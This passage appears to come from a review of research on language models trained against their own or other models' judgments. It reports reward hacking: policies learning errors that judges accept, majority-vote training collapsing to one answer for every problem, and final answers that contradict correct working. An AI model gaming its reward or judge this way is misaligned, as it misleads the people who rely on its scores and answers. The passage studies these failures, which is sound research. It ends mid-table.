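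| Round 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| Round 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

Plain self-rewarding lost almost 12 points, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.4 to 59.3 per cent. Most of the loss came in the last two rounds, and many studies of repeated training stop before that point. CREAM gained about 3 points over three rounds and then lost about 1.

The plain method's judge was unstable. After the first round, its rankings matched the previous model's on only 39 per cent of pairs, less than would be expected by chance. The two models picked the same best and worst answers for 3 per cent of prompts, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Under CREAM, agreement between successive models was 73 per cent after the first round and 92 per cent after the second.

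A judge can agree with an earlier model and still be wrong, which limited CREAM's gains on the weaker Llama 2 model. Over two rounds, CREAM raised its average accuracy only from 49.35 to 50.51 per cent, while plain self-rewarding cut it to 40.08 per cent. A third version, which took its labels from an external reward model helped by the correct answers, reached 59.35 per cent. CREAM's consistency check prevented a collapse in both Llama 2 and Llama 3, but it was a poor substitute for a good judge when the model was weak. With Llama 3, whose own rankings were more reliable, CREAM finished the second round slightly ahead of the version with outside labels.

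### A reward model anchored by an answer checker

On mathematics problems, developers can train the judge on labels from a program that checks answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning for ten passes over 10,000 problems. The judge was a separate 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that saw both the correct answer and the policy's answer.

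Giving the judge the correct answer helped a great deal. On a test of whether mathematical answers were right, the judge scored 89.4 per cent, while existing reward models that saw no correct answer scored between 47 and 53 per cent. A program that simply extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one scored 79.9 per cent. The program accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of all the correct answers because it often fails to read unusual formats.

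Hong and colleagues use the strict program to train a more flexible judge, the reward model, which in turn trains the policy. At every training step, the policy writes 16 answers to each problem, and the reward model's scores update the policy. The method then picks one answer that the program accepts, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. If the program accepts the rewrite, the language model tries again. The reward model learns to score the original above the rewrite. The program rejects many correct answers, so some rewrites may still be correct, but this should be uncommon because the language model was asked to introduce an error.

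With a fixed copy of the same reward model as the judge, the average reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, around step 120, while the Qwen policy's accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 58 per cent to below 52. By the end, accuracy was 29.7 per cent, far below the 54.6 per cent the model had scored before training. With the updated judge, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05 per cent.

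Across five mathematics tests, the jointly trained Qwen model averaged 58.02 per cent, up from 54.93. The paper reports an average of 38.91 with the fixed judge, but the five scores it lists average 29.2, so performance probably fell further than reported. The Llama model showed the same pattern, falling from 38.50 to 24.80 per cent with the fixed judge and rising to 42.69 with the updated one.

The updated judge's accuracy on the fixed test stayed close to 89.7 per cent throughout, and the fixed judge had scored 89.4, yet the two led to very different policies. The test contains answers from other models, so it can't show whether the current policy has found a weakness in the judge.

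It is less clear how much the learned judge added. A policy rewarded by the checking program alone averaged 57.48 per cent for Qwen and 42.19 for Llama, about half a point below joint training in both cases. Most of the gain came from the program, either directly or through the judge it trained.

### Rewriting the marking scheme

Writing and role-play have no answer key. For these tasks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed in *EvoRS* and changed its marking scheme. The judge was Qwen3.5-27B, and the main policy, trained by reinforcement learning, was the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

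The marking scheme consists of connected scoring steps. Some give a graded score, others check a list of requirements or deduct points for particular flaws, and a final step combines the results. After every five training steps, an AI agent called the designer reads recent answers and their marks and looks for a problem. If it finds one, it proposes several revised schemes. The researchers' system then marks the same answers with the current scheme and each proposal, and adopts the proposal that best fixes the problem without disturbing marks that were already sound. If no proposal does this, the scheme stays unchanged.

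Changing how the judge scores answers can matter as much as changing the criteria. If a policy starts inventing statistics, adding a criterion about supported claims may barely lower a graded score, because the answer still does well on the other criteria. A deduction for unsupported claims penalizes the invented statistics directly.

Three language models from other developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, judged the final answers. On writing, the policy trained with the changing scheme scored 57.0 out of 100, compared with 54.9 before training and 56.3 with a fixed rubric. On role-play it scored 65.7, compared with 60.9 before training and 59.9 with the fixed rubric. The researchers also counted how often each policy's answers showed reward-hacking patterns from a set they had defined before the comparison and hidden from the designer. On writing, the rate was 7.7 per cent before training,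 13.8 per cent with the fixed rubric and 6.5 per cent with the changing scheme.

The most informative comparison used the final marking scheme from the beginning. If the gain came from having found a better scheme, this should have worked at least as well as updating the scheme during training. The policy trained this way scored 56.3 on writing, the same as with the simple fixed rubric, and 60.6 on role-play, slightly below the untrained policy. Updating the scheme as the policy changes therefore appears to matter, at least on role-play, where the gaps are large. On writing, it gains only 0.7 points over the fixed rubric.

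No people rated the answers, so none of the scores would reflect a fault that all these language models miss. The policy and the marker are also both Qwen models, though the marker is larger and isn't updated along with the policy.

### Can the policy and the judge settle into a shared error?

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that policies and judges that adapt to each other often converge on "shared blind spots". Any judge reduces many qualities to one score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a made-up one, can score the same. Training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. If the judge learns from the policy's new answers without an independent source of labels, it may come to treat made-up proofs as normal good answers. They offer this as a hypothesis.

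*CREAM* describes self-rewarding as two alternating steps. First the model labels pairs in the way that best fits its current ranking, and then it trains to fit those labels. Neither step raises the loss, and the loss can't fall below zero, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the process converges. Their proof doesn't properly account for the model's answers changing every round. Even if the proof holds, it guarantees only that the model and its labels will come to agree, whether or not they are right.

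CREAM's figures suggest that successive judges share some of their mistakes. They agreed on 92 per cent of pairs of answers, but ranked at most 70 per cent of pairs correctly on tests with known better answers. If both figures held for the same pairs, the current judge would be wrong on at least 30 per cent of them and the previous judge would disagree with it on only 8 per cent, so both would make the same mistake on at least 22 per cent. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different sets of answers. Meta-Rewarding's results suggest the same, since its judge gave higher and higher marks while its agreement with people was the same at the end as at the start.

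Other results count against the idea that a shared error is the usual outcome. The worst decline in the CREAM experiments came from a judge whose rankings kept changing, which looks more like instability than a fixed error. Making that judge more consistent raised accuracy for three rounds. In Meta-Rewarding, GPT-4 continued to prefer each new model's answers, although it may share some of the model's biases. The judge's agreement with people was no worse at the end than at the start.

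Cooper is the clearest case of a policy and a judge training together without a shared error becoming established, but the judge's labels came from a program with the correct answers. Hong and colleagues did not test a judge that learned from its own labels, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the program and how much came simply from updating the judge.

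## What happens when the reward is the model's agreement with itself?

Mathematics and science problems often have a short final answer, such as a number, so a model can judge its own work by solving a problem many times and counting how often it reaches each answer. The most common answer is treated as correct. Attempts that end in that answer earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. This is called a majority-vote reward, although the most common answer does not need more than half the votes.

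Because the current policy casts all the votes, the model judges itself without reference answers. Unlike the judge in Self-Rewarding, it never reads and grades a finished answer.

### When the vote is a good guide

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a reinforcement learning method on this reward. At each step, the model writes 32 answers to each of 16 problems. A program extracts the final answers, finds the most common one for each problem, and rewards the answers that match it. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the other answers to the same problem, and less likely if it is below. The updated model writes the answers for the next step, so each step is a very small round of writing, judging and training. A run can have more than a thousand steps.

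The method relies on correct attempts agreeing with each other more than wrong ones do. Suppose a model solves a problem 45 per cent of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 per cent of the time. One attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, but the most common answer in 32 attempts will almost always be right, so training on it can raise accuracy. However, if the model tends to make one particular mistake, that mistake can become the most common answer.

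### Why the leading answer takes over

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the risk as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the model is most likely to give to a problem $x$ before training. As training on the majority vote continues, the probability $\pi(y^*\mid x)$ converges to 1, whether or not $y^*$ is correct. In effect, the reward trains the model to maximise $\log \pi(y^*\mid x)$.

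Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a problem 40 per cent of the time and the correct answer 35 per cent of the time, with the other 25 per cent scattered over many answers. Suppose also that the most common answer wins the vote each time, and that each update doubles its odds while the remaining answers keep their proportions to each other.

| Updates | Leading wrong answer (%) | Right answer (%) | Judge–truth gap (points) |
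|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 1 | 57 | 25 | 32 |
| 2 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| 3 | 84 | 9 | 75 |
| 5 | 96 | 3 | 93 |

The judge accepts only the leading answer, so the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.96 while accuracy falls from 35 per cent to 3 per cent. If the right answer had started at 40 per cent and the wrong one at 35 per cent, the same calculation would give a final accuracy of 96 per cent.

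Real votes are noisier than this. With 32 attempts, the wrong answer gets 12.8 votes on average and the right one 11.2, so the wrong answer wins about 63 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A few chance votes early on could put the right answer ahead, and training would then favor it. The proposition is therefore best read as a tendency when the two answers get similar shares of the vote.

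The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model does little to stop a model from becoming certain of a wrong answer. Raising the wrong answer's probability from 40 per cent to 100 per cent requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/0.40)$, or 0.92. Shafayat and colleagues weighted the penalty by 0.001, so the change adds a penalty of about 0.0009 and raises the reward by 0.60.

Average accuracy can still rise a lot. Suppose the right answer is the model's most common answer on 60 of 100 problems, and the model gives it 45 per cent of the time on each. On the other 40, a wrong answer is most common, and the model gives the right one 20 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy is then 35 per cent. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60 per cent, which the starting model could have reached by voting over its own samples. The trained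 model also never solves the other 40 problems, which it used to get right one time in five.

### One answer for every problem

Shafayat and colleagues mostly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open model trained heavily on mathematics. They used three sets of training problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past papers of the AIME (an American competition), and 17,398 mostly harder competition problems from DAPO. As an outside check, they measured average accuracy on three competition sets kept out of training: the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME, and problems from the AMC, an easier contest.

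At first, the vote worked about as well as an answer key. On all three training sets, the model's best accuracy was about double its starting accuracy. On MATH and AIME, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained with the true answers, within statistical uncertainty.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was about three-quarters of the final level reached with true answers. At the same time, the average self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model gave the final answer 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. Before training, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, the model worked through the problem step by step. Afterwards, it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1, instead of the correct answer, 8.

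A policy that gives every problem the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward. Shafayat and colleagues say we should expect training to end there, especially when agreeing is easier than learning to solve the problems. But a policy that gave each problem its own fixed answer would earn just as much, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the model converged on 1.

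The convergence argument doesn't explain this either, because it treats each problem separately, and the most common answer to most DAPO problems was surely not 1 to begin with. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so accuracy peaked around the middle of the first pass. The model had not yet seen any problem twice, so repeated votes can't have locked in its first answer to each one. It must have learned a habit that carried over to new problems, and always giving the same answer is a simple habit that earns the reward on all of them.

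Another experiment supports this explanation. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on the test problems, without their answers, and then had it vote on them. The model ended up giving a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy didn't collapse. The researchers think the small number of problems prevented a collapse. The 2024 AIME has only 30, and once all 32 attempts at a problem agree, none scores above the average, so training on that problem stops changing the model. The gain over letting the untrained model vote was small, as expected if training mostly makes the model more consistent in giving the answers that were already winning.

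The results on MATH and AIME are also less reassuring than they seem. Performance on MATH collapsed too when training continued for more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. The AIME run lasted ten passes but only about 570 steps, which is roughly when the DAPO run peaked. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without extra training in reasoning, was stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

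### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies, the simplest of which was to stop training early. They held out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, with the correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this kept most of the gains. The method does require a small answer key.

They also tried labelling the problems once, using votes from the untrained model, and keeping those labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the original method. With fixed labels, answering 1 earns a reward only on problems whose label is 1, so the model can no longer score well by giving every problem the same answer. However, labels that were wrong at the start remain wrong.

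The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers chose these problems either by how often the untrained model solved them or, without needing the correct answers, by how many of its attempts agreed. Neither version collapsed over three passes, and both reached accuracy comparable to training with true answers on all of DAPO. Three passes over a third of the data take about as many steps as one pass over all of it, and the full-data run had started to decline well before that point.

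The model may have avoided collapse partly because it soon had little left to learn from the easy problems. Its average self-reward quickly rose close to 1 and settled around 0.9, so most attempts already agreed. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that it could still collapse with longer training. Training on the same easy problems also kept Qwen3-14B-Base from collapsing.

### Which models can learn from their own votes

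Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried the majority-vote reward on smaller models, with 1,024 training problems and 16 votes on each. They left out problems that a model always or never solved. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the one model specialised in mathematics, improved on both mathematics and science, but the others failed. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model improved on science for a while and then collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate on mathematics while its training reward rose.

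They also tested a reward that involves no vote. It measures the model's confidence in each next token by how far its predicted probabilities are from equal across all tokens. All the models collapsed under it, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, after about 200 steps. A model can raise this reward by becoming more certain of whatever it writes, whether or not its final answer matches any other answer.

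Another of their experiments helps separate the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by labels that change. They replaced the correct answers to some of 2,048 problems with the model's own most common wrong answers, which are the mistakes a vote would make, and kept the labels fixed. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70 per cent of the labels replaced. Llama got worse once half were wrong, and so did Qwen on problems about graphs and grids, which its earlier training had probably covered less. A strong starting model can therefore tolerate many wrong labels, at least for the few hundred steps of these runs. This result and Shafayat and colleagues' results with fixed votes suggest that the collapse came mainly from labels that changed as the policy changed.

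Rahman and colleagues then tried to prepare Llama to learn from its own votes. They trained the 3-billion-parameter base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on written reasoning for 43,500 problems. After that, training on the majority vote substantially improved its accuracy on unseen problems. Training on only the final solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. Without the mathematical text, the reasoning examples produced modest gains.

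The preparation used outside labels, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. The vote could then reflect what the model had learned from checked solutions.

### Right working, wrong answer

Rahman and colleagues print two answers that a Qwen2.5-3B model wrote at step 846 of training on science problems with majority vote as the reward. One problem asked for a sugar solution of a given concentration in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out that it needed 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 grams, but gave its final answer as 0. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a constant torque and friction. The model reached the right formula but again gave 0 as its final answer. Both answers earned the full reward because all its other attempts at these problems also ended in 0.

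According to Rahman and colleagues, the model gave the same answer to every problem. The two printed examples show that its final answer can fail to follow from its working, but they can't show how often the working was still correct, so it's unclear how much of its ability the model kept. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it gave the model no direct incentive to get the working wrong.

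If the working is a fair guide to what the model would otherwise conclude, this is a failure of honesty as well as accuracy. Readers expect the last line to state the result of the calculation, but here the last line contradicts that result. The model need not intend to mislead anyone. It gives the final answer that earns its reward. Someone who reads the working can still find 68.4 grams, but someone who reads only the last line, or a program that extracts it, gets 0.

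The MASK benchmark could miss a model that answers 0 even when its working leads to a different answer. MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones, so if both are 0, it would score the model as inaccurate rather than dishonest. Evaluators would have to compare the answer with the working to find the problem.

The DAPO model's collapse is different. After 1,200 steps it no longer wrote any working, so its answers had nothing to contradict.

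A model can also give correct answers that its reasoning doesn't support, even when the reward comes from true answers. Rahman and colleagues trained models on just eight problems with an answer key, then had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the reasoning supported the final answer. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. They conclude that Llama had memorised many of the answers. The measurement used only eight problems with 16 attempts each, and it relied on o3's judgement, though two other models agreed fairly well with o3 on a sample.

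Training on the majority vote can also remove signs of doubt. Before training, the model in the worked example gave several different answers to the same problem, so anyone who asked it a few times would have noticed that it was unsure. After training, it gives the same wrong answer almost every time, which looks like a firm belief even though the model has learned nothing new about the problem.

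### Rewarding the route to the answer

Zhang and colleagues warned in June 2025 that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They proposed a reward that also takes the model's working into account. Rahman and colleagues later reported something close to this exploit for science.

Their method, CoVo, splits each attempt into steps. After each step, it measures how likely the model would be to give each of the final answers that its attempts produced. Two numbers summarise the attempt:

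- *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the attempt's own final answer is the most likely one.
- *Volatility* is how far through the attempt the model last favored a different answer, from 0 at the start to nearly 1 at the end.

On MMLU, average consistency was 0.82 for correct attempts and 0.24 for wrong ones. On MATH problems, average volatility was 0.27 for correct attempts and 0.82 for wrong ones. CoVo rewards answers whose attempts have high consistency and low volatility, averaged over all the attempts that gave the same answer. An answer with 11 votes can beat one with 13 if the attempts behind it moved towards it more steadily. CoVo also gives a small bonus for less predictable reasoning, which is meant to keep the attempts varied.

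The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, in per cent. The majority-vote column is an existing method called TTRL.

| Model | Untrained | True answers | Majority vote | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the three training methods are indistinguishable here. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for CoVo in that its rewards stayed accurate during training, while majority-vote rewards became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them.

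The Llama result also conflicts with that of Rahman and colleagues, who found that a majority vote made the same model worse at mathematics. The two teams used different training problems, and Rahman and colleagues trained for long enough to see the decline, so the length of training could explain some of the difference. No one has run the two set-ups side by side.

CoVo might have caught the sucrose answer early on. If a few attempts had still ended in 68.4, the model would probably have favored that number over 0 after the calculation, so the attempts ending in 0 would have had low consistency. But CoVo only compares final answers that the attempts produced. Once every attempt ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare, so every attempt has perfect consistency and earns the same reward apart from the bonus.

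## Does a model trained on its own verdicts become more correct or only more convincing?

A finished answer can persuade a judge that reads it, a risk that majority voting avoids. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested such a judge on mathematics problems with known solutions. After training, the judge accepted many more answers, but no more answers were correct. The study is a single-author preprint, and its largest effects come from a setting that holds the model's accuracy down.

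### A check that neither the policy nor the judge sees

Zhou trained Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K. One model served as both policy and judge, and each round went as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 training problems. It returns only a final answer and a short trace of its working, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off.
2. The same model, as the judge, reads the problem, the answer and the trace, and scores the answer from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
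3. An accepted answer becomes the chosen one and a rejected answer to the same problem becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, for at most 96 optimisation steps.

The marking prompt tells the judge to be strict and to solve the problem independently, but it also asks for the score first and the explanation last. A judge that follows that order gives its mark before it has written any working.

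Zhou calls the outside measure a *hidden anchor*. A program checks the policy's final answer to each test problem against the answer key. The key never appears in a prompt to the policy or the judge, and it isn't used in training. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so it is usually clear whether an answer matches.

The main result is for the 4-billion-parameter model on all 1,319 test problems. Before training, the judge accepted 71.6 per cent of its answers and 20.9 per cent were correct. After training, averaged over three runs with different random choices, the judge accepted 93.8 per cent and 20.2 per cent were correct. The judge–truth gap grew from 51 to about 74 percentage points.

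### Where the extra acceptances came from

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $T$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The judge's acceptance rate $p$ is then

$$p = aT + (1-a)F$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T)$$

The first term on the right is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected.

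Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had $a = 0.209$, $T = 0.964$ and $F = 0.651$. Accepted correct answers therefore made up 20.1 per cent of all answers and accepted wrong answers 51.5 per cent, for the observed acceptance rate of 71.6 per cent. In the run for which Zhou reports these rates after training, $T$ was still 0.965 but $F$ had risen to 0.906, so nearly all the extra acceptances were of wrong answers.

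A more lenient judge could have produced the same figures, since the judge's weights change along with the policy's. Zhou tested this by having the untrained judge mark the wrong answers that the policy gave to 128 test problems before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter model's errors from before training and 89 per cent of those from after. For the 8-billion-parameter model, whose judge was the strictest at the start, the rate rose from 44 to 93 per cent. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the errors themselves had become more acceptable to the untrained judge. Accepted errors were shorter on average after training, so the length bias that inflated other judges' scores can't explain this result.

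The gap can't exceed $1-a$, because $F$ is at most 1 and the second term only lowers the gap. With 20 per cent of answers correct, a judge that accepts everything has a gap of 80 points, and no judge can do worse. This limit is arithmetic, so no experiment could break it, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. In the experiments, the gap reached 73.5 points out of a possible 79. Zhou also states the limit using the accuracy *before* training, and that version could fail if training made the policy less accurate.

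### More rounds, larger models and a correct reward

Zhou's first audit corresponds to the untrained model and the second comes one iteration later, so the jump from 72 to 94 per cent seems to reflect a single DPO update. To check whether the jump lasted, Zhou ran the five-round loop three times and audited 128 test problems after each round. The judge's acceptance rate climbed to around 90 per cent and stayed there. Accuracy changed by 2.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the audit showed no clear gain or loss.

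The plateau may occur partly because the loop runs out of training pairs. A problem yields a pair only if the judge accepts at least one of the four answers and rejects at least one. If the judge accepted each answer independently 72 per cent of the time, roughly 90 of the 128 problems would yield a pair. At 94 per cent, fewer than 30 would. The true numbers are probably lower, since answers to the same problem tend to get the same verdict.

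The gap was large at every model size. On the 128-problem audit, accuracy before training ranged from 18 per cent for the smallest model to 42 per cent for the largest, and the gap after training ranged from 64 points down to 53.

Zhou then replaced the judge with the answer key during training and kept everything else the same. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. With the exact-match reward, the gap moved by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points. The rise in acceptance therefore came from training against the judge, not from DPO itself. The judge is less clearly the cause of the flat accuracy, because even perfect labels improved accuracy only slightly in so short a run.

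### Do other judges accept the same errors?

Zhou had four other models mark the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers, without further training. The table gives the results for all test problems, in per cent. The rates for correct answers are calculated from Zhou's reported figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | after | Correct answers accepted, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
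| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |

Every judge accepted more errors after training, including judges not used in it. One of these was a Gemma model from Google, so the policy had not merely learned a quirk of its own judge. The larger Qwen judges were harder to fool but still accepted more than three-quarters of the errors.

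Zhou calls this a shared blind spot, which fits Gemma better than Llama. Llama accepted only 9 points more of the errors and 10 points fewer of the correct answers. More than half of its loss in telling right from wrong came from rejecting correct answers, which more persuasive errors wouldn't cause. Requiring a judge to commit to its own answer first restored the lost accuracy, but combining the judges didn't.

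### A second model family, with mixed results

Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs audited on 256 test problems each. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 54 per cent to between 75 and 82 per cent. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. The only deliberate difference between the runs was the random seed, so whether a policy learns to exploit the judge's weakness in a short run depends partly on chance.

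The inflated Gemma runs also differed from the Qwen ones. Before training, 14 per cent of Gemma's outputs hit the length limit and stopped mid-answer. After training, 40 to 44 per cent did so in the three inflated runs, compared with 12 and 23 per cent in the other two. Qwen's accepted errors, by contrast, had become shorter. The two families' errors seem to have come to be accepted in different ways, although an untrained Qwen3-4B judge also accepted many more of Gemma's errors in the two inflated runs that Zhou had it mark.

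A third policy, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the effect more weakly. Its judge accepted only 13 per cent of its own errors before training, so the policy had few accepted errors to learn from.

### Choosing the answer the judge likes best

The effect can occur without training. Zhou took the 120 most recent problems of a suitable type from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each. The model then judged its own programs, and hidden unit tests checked whether they worked. The model could reason step by step before answering.

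With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the researcher kept whichever of 16 programs the judge rated highest, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Selecting from 16 programs can help only on problems where some of them work and some don't. When none of them work, more attempts make it more likely that one looks right to the judge.

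The judge's instructions also had a very large effect. Llama-3.1-8B marked the same programs under two prompts. Under the strict prompt, its acceptance rate was 11 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, and under a more lenient one it was 72 points above. At least some of any gap between a judge's verdicts and the truth therefore reflects how strict the developer's wording makes the judge.

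Zhou reports a similar gap of 35 points on 30 competition mathematics problems, where an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model judged its own 16 attempts. That result is less reliable because a fifth of the attempts hit the length limit and nearly a third had no readable final answer.

### What changes when the model can reason

The headline gap was possible because Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B solves about 93 per cent of these GSM8K problems when it can reason through them, but only 21 per cent in the suppressed format. Zhou used this format to create a policy that makes many errors on a task with a reliable answer key. A developer training a real model on GSM8K would have no reason to suppress its reasoning.

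With reasoning switched on, accuracy before training was 76 to 88 per cent, and the gap between the judge's score and actual accuracy was only 8.6 to 12.5 points. In one of these tests, a single run on a harder variant of GSM8K, the model began with 84 per cent of its answers correct, and after training the judge accepted 54 per cent of the wrong ones. The gap was still small because there were few wrong answers to accept. A gap of 9 points therefore shows that the judge's score is nearly right on average, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can catch an error.

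Another limit is that many of the supporting results, including the five-round runs and the comparison of model sizes, come from audits on the same 128 test problems. At 30 per cent accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 4 points. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model got 30.5 per cent of these problems right, compared with 20.9 per cent of the full test, so the subset was also easier. The headline run, with 1,319 problems and three repeats, is therefore by far the strongest evidence in the study.

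Zhou combines these limits to show that a judge's score can become almost worthless when the policy is usually wrong. The results are less informative about a policy that is usually right. Developers are likely to face the first case when they train a model on problems at the edge of its ability, and they are also least likely to have an answer key for those problems.

### Fixed judges and written-out solutions

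In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike in Zhou's design, the policies wrote out ordinary solutions, and the judges were separate models that stayed fixed. A judge read the problem and the solution and answered yes or no, and the reward was its confidence in "yes". The outside measure was accuracy on 200 test problems, using the answer the policy considered most likely.

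The table shows five of the twelve combinations, in per cent.

| Judge | Policy size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 150 steps | Acceptance before | Acceptance after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61 | 61 | 66 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 61 | 59 | 69 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 61 | 43 | 78 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 33 | 30 | 60 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 33 | 2 | 62 | 100 |

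Acceptance rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it. No combination's average accuracy rose by more than 3.7 points at any checkpoint, about one standard error, and under the weaker judges it fell substantially. So acceptance can rise without accuracy even when the policy isn't its own judge and shows its working.

The last row also exceeds Zhou's limit when that limit is calculated from accuracy before training. A policy that starts with 33 per cent of its answers correct should have a gap of at most 67 points, but this one ended with a gap of 98. Zhou's policies stayed about as accurate as they began, so the two versions of the limit gave almost the same number.

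Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points in accuracy on 500 test problems, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which chance could explain. For that policy, as for Zhou's, flat accuracy under a judge shows little about the judge, because the same recipe barely helped even with perfect labels.

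The policies' accuracy on the partly random solutions they wrote for training rose in eleven of the twelve combinations, so a developer could easily have thought they were improving. Wang checked four of the rising combinations at step 50 and found that most of the rise came from the policy varying its answers less. In one of them, the larger policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy on the training solutions went from 51 per cent to a peak of 74. At step 50, this policy's accuracy on random samples had risen by 23 points, while its accuracy on the most likely answer had risen by 3.5, within the margin of error. It had mostly learned to write its existing best guess more often, much as the majority-vote models did. Rewarding correct answers produced the same early rise.

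With the smaller policy, larger Qwen judges accepted a smaller share of wrong answers late in training: 99 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 86 per cent for the 3-billion one and 47 per cent for the 7-billion one. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76 per cent and the 7-billion OLMo judge 89 per cent, so size alone does not reliably predict a judge's performance across model families.

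Wang found weaker transfer than Zhou did. Llama-3.2-3B re-graded wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Errors that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama at all, and errors that had fooled the two larger ones fooled it only partly. Wang's policies were small, and Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, so an independent rerun would be useful.

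One accepted answer illustrates the kind of error the judges missed. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy and wrote the sum 5 + 8 + 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer with a calibrated score of 0.82 out of 1.

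### Why a well-argued error passes

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how much a judge's verdict depends on the reasoning presented with an answer. They had models answer 500 questions from each of four datasets, then asked other models whether each answer was correct. The judge saw only the answer in one condition and also saw the reasoning that produced it in the other. They did not train any model against the judge.

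The table shows the share of wrong answers that were accepted on Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and 23 per cent were correct. Tu and colleagues report accepted errors as a share of all answers, so each figure in the table is theirs divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

| Judge | Answer only (%) | Answer and reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
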